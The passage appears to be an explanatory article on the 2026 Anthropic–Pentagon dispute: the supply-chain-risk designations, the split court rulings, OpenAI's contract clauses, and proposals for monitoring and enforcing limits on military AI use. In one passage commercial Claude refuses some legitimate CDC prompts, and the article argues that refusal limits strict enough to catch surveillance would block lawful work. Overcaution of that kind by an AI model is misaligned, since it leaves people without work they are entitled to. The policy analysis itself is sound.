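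Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that it couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He wrote that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

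Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a company that endangers the military would not also be a supplier the military can't do without.

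On Thursday Anthropic published Amodei's refusal. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He wrote that the two disputed uses had "never been included in our contracts".

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others got six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts.

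Several agencies cut off access within hours. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

On 4 March Anthropic received the formal letters designating it a risk. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

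### The government's case and the company's

Michael had explained the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed a red line. The company's terms restricted the Pentagon more than the law did, which he considered an attempt to gain a veto. He also complained that Anthropic had wanted a role in approving operations, had questioned how the military used Claude during active operations, and had turned hostile in the press during negotiations.

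The charge about approving operations came from a meeting on 4 December. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Suppose an officer has minutes to decide whether letting Claude help direct a defence against incoming drones counts as fully autonomous warfare. She can guess and risk breaching the contract, or call Anthropic and let a private company decide how American forces defend themselves. A military has good reason to avoid depending on a supplier for such decisions, even one whose judgement it respects.

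Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, made Hegseth's point more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over its lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the technology will do.

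Anthropic replied that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave it no role in operational decisions. It also told the court that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. To update an installed model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

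The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Lin accepted it could do, but a poor reason to forbid a boot supplier from using Claude. The government's lawyers conceded that no law authorised that part of Hegseth's order.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had sent two letters based on two different laws, and each law sends challenges to a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington.)

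| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the first designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | California district court | Ruled the orders and the first designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

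In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to stay the Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" (order excerpted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital technology during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

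Many outsiders supported Anthropic, including retired officers, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm, filed a brief for 149 former judges, who argued that ordinary judicial review has no exception for national security. In November a Trump-aligned think tank backed the Pentagon in a brief that cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

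In California, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because of how the company dealt with the press. The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond before blacklisting it. The law behind the first designation covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin thought this meant covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She rejected only Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

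The second law also covers the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a system. The D.C. Circuit's majority took this to include arranging, operating or controlling the system, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, Anthropic's motives don't matter. In passages quoted by ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might use Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions.

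By this stage the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could tamper with an installed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. The judges also cited past refusals. Lin's order describes one case in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

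The two courts could both be right about what counts as a supply-chain risk, because the laws are worded differently. It's harder to see how both could be right about retaliation, since they judged the same campaign against the company and only Lin found that the government was punishing speech. The majority also reads "manipulate" so broadly that a defence secretary could make much the same claim about any major AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

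On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

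Going by these latest reports, one designation is void and the other is in force at the start of December 2026. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies can still buy it. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that the Pentagon planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. Yet Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April.

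Anthropic kept its limits on how its models are used and lost most of its business with the Pentagon. Those limits no longer restrain the Pentagon where it uses other companies' models, so what those companies' contracts forbid now matters more.

### OpenAI's contract, before and after

*On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a blog post, quotes part of OpenAI's first agreement with the Pentagon. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) prints the clauses the two sides added a few days later.

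| Subject | First text | Amendment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes, consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols | No change announced | The law and the protocols can change |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No change announced | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
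| Surveillance of Americans | Protected only "private information" | Rules out intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | Surveillance that nobody intended |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not covered | Rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring with it | Searches aimed at someone else |
| The Pentagon's intelligence agencies | No exclusion announced | The Pentagon affirmed that they will not use the service | A new agreement could let them in |

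The clause on purchased data closed an important gap that SiliconANGLE (2026) had pointed out in the first text, since brokers can sell records of people's movements. Excluding intelligence agencies would also keep out some of the most likely users of a surveillance tool. But The Intercept (2026) noted that OpenAI's muddled messages that week had raised further doubts about how much it would do for the government.

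OpenAI relies on more than the wording of its contract with the Pentagon. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, it says that it provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems and keeps its own staff involved. It is confident that these measures prevent the Pentagon from using the models to power autonomous weapons. Cloud-only access does make it harder to put a model inside a drone that has to work without a connection, but it would not stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets and sending them to a connected drone.

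### How small words change a limit

Suppose the Pentagon buys phone location data for everyone in an American city. One analyst asks a model to list the people who attended a protest. Another asks it to trace a foreign suspect's contacts, and the answer includes hundreds of Americans. Whether each set of terms permits these requests depends on a few words.

| Terms | Listing the protesters | Tracing the foreigner's contacts |
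|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Allowed if the law allows it | Allowed if the law allows it |
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Probably forbidden | Unclear, because it depends on what counts as "mass" |
| OpenAI's first text | Probably allowed, because the data is bought | Probably allowed |
| OpenAI's amended text | Forbidden as deliberate monitoring | Probably allowed, because the Americans were not the target |

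An "any lawful use" clause adds no limit beyond the law, so it has the same gaps as the law and loosens whenever the law does. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" in OpenAI's amendment creates a milder version of this problem. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the amendment forbids only surveillance that is already illegal, although that reading would leave the sentence about purchased data with little purpose.

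The words "deliberate" and "intentional" make a breach depend on what someone meant rather than on what the model did. If a search collects information on ten thousand Americans by accident, they lose as much privacy as if an analyst had sought it. It is reasonable to protect honest analysts from breaching a contract by mistake, as these words do, but a contract could give that protection and still require the analyst to delete what the search wrongly collected.

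A requirement of "human oversight" is loose enough that a person can meet it without having time to think. If a system recommends 600 targets an hour and one officer approves each of them, she has six seconds per target and makes each decision only in a formal sense. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum time for it. OpenAI's clause on weapons relies on such rules, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without asking OpenAI.

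### Who can see whether the limit holds

Even a perfectly worded limit may fail if nobody can tell when the customer breaks it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's two limits as purely contractual. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts or directly see how the military uses Claude, so it would probably have learned from the press if an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance in 2025. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't block anything.

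A developer in this position can ask questions, but when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation, Michael cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. Other suppliers have probably noticed that asking can count against them.

The case also shows why checking and control are hard to separate. Anthropic's best evidence that it posed no danger was that it couldn't watch or switch off its model, which also meant that it couldn't enforce its limits. If it had been able to cut off a general who broke those limits, Michael's fear would have been well founded.

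OpenAI's staff may see more, because the company runs its models in the cloud. But those with clearances could face prosecution for telling the public what they saw, and even their own managers might not be cleared to hear it.

If OpenAI did find a breach, it's unclear what the company could do. Lawfare reports that the Pentagon seems to have used "other transaction" agreements for these deals, which fall outside the main rulebook for federal contracts. The only limits and dispute procedures are then the ones the parties negotiated, so anyone who hasn't read the whole agreement can't tell whether the limits are enforceable.

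Developers who publish their models for anyone to download know even less about how people use them. Some attach licences that forbid certain uses. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that prohibited, for example, using it to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shares the model must pass on the same restrictions. A court could enforce such a licence, but the developer first has to learn who broke it.

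Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use and spying. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Days later Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and soon extended this to some allies. The prohibition had therefore failed to stop the Chinese researchers, whom Meta could hardly sue, and Meta had lifted it for the American government, which was best placed to comply. Meta reasonably argued that America shouldn't go without a tool its rivals already had, but nobody who had relied on the original restriction had any say in the exception.

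### Turner's framework

Alex Turner tried to solve several of these problems in the terms he drafted for Google, published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner, 2026). One of its two main standards says that no system using the company's AI may select and attack targets unless a named person makes an independent judgement about each attack. A system fails this standard if its recommendations come too fast for that, so approval by the officer with six seconds per target would not count as human control. The standard does not cover defences against incoming missiles, which removes the officer's problem with the drones.

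The other standard forbids using bulk data to profile people who aren't already individual subjects of an investigation. It covers purchased data and requires a judge's approval to profile anyone in the United States. It would stop the analyst from listing the protesters. It would also protect the Americans who turned up in the search for a foreigner, because their rights don't depend on whom the analyst was looking for.

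Turner then made the permitted uses depend on what the company could monitor. Work that might involve targeting or profiling would have to run on servers the company can monitor, and the company would have to be able to suspend the service within 72 hours. On networks with no outside connection, the military would get only specialised models, such as ones for translation or maintenance, with other abilities removed as far as possible. The licences for these models would expire after a year.

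If a government demanded "all lawful use", the company would ask to see the legal memos justifying the use. A few members of the review body would hold security clearances and give their colleagues an unclassified verdict. Any employee on a covered project could ask whether it complied, and could refuse to keep working on it if managers overruled a finding that it did not.

These definitions are much better than those in the known contracts, but the enforcement is less convincing. Turner's power to suspend the service is what Michael said he feared from Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit has since accepted a weaker form of control as grounds for a blacklisting. Turner added that the company's leaders would decide whether to use the power during a war, and could restrict particular functions instead if cutting off the service would endanger soldiers. That might reassure a general a little, but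 it also weakens the threat of suspension.

The public would learn very little from this arrangement. The yearly report would stay inside the company, and lawyers would sit in on the review body's discussions so that the company could keep those discussions out of court. Turner, who had to persuade the company, presents this secrecy as an advantage for it, but someone the military had wrongly profiled would probably object to it.

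### Limits in the model, outside auditors and new laws

A developer could instead train its model to refuse forbidden work. The limit would then apply wherever the model is used, including on a secret network. But a model handles one request at a time, and mass surveillance can consist of thousands of ordinary requests to summarise a file or match a name. A model strict enough to catch them would refuse a lot of legitimate work, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control. A government that holds a copy of the model may also be able to retrain it. And the D.C. Circuit's majority relied on such built-in restrictions in Claude when it upheld the designation.

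An outside auditor avoids the worst of the conflict between checking and control. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* proposes independent technical bodies with security clearances and legal authority to verify that safeguards work in classified systems. It also wants developers to publish which protections their government contracts include and which they have waived. An inspector could have access to the Pentagon's logs without being able to disable a weapon in the middle of a battle. She would need to report to someone outside the department, such as a congressional committee, because the Pentagon could otherwise shelve her findings, as the War Department did with the petition of 1945.

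Legislation would give her that authority and also set the limits. It would apply to every supplier, so a company could no longer win business by being less strict than its rivals. The Pentagon favours contracts that permit "any lawful use", so if Congress forbade the military to profile Americans with purchased data, every such contract would rule out such profiling from the day the law took effect. Turner's framework lets the company retire a standard once Congress has passed an adequate law with independent enforcement.

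Someone still has to notice when officials ignore a law. The statute behind the first designation required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. He sent congressional committees six identical letters that included neither. The omission mattered because Anthropic knew that the government had blacklisted it, could afford to sue, and got the records into open court. People under secret surveillance usually don't know they have grounds to sue, so a duty to report misuse would help them more than a right to complain. According to The Vanguard USA, the Senate has a bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, but a supplier that can't see how the military uses its model could report little misuse.
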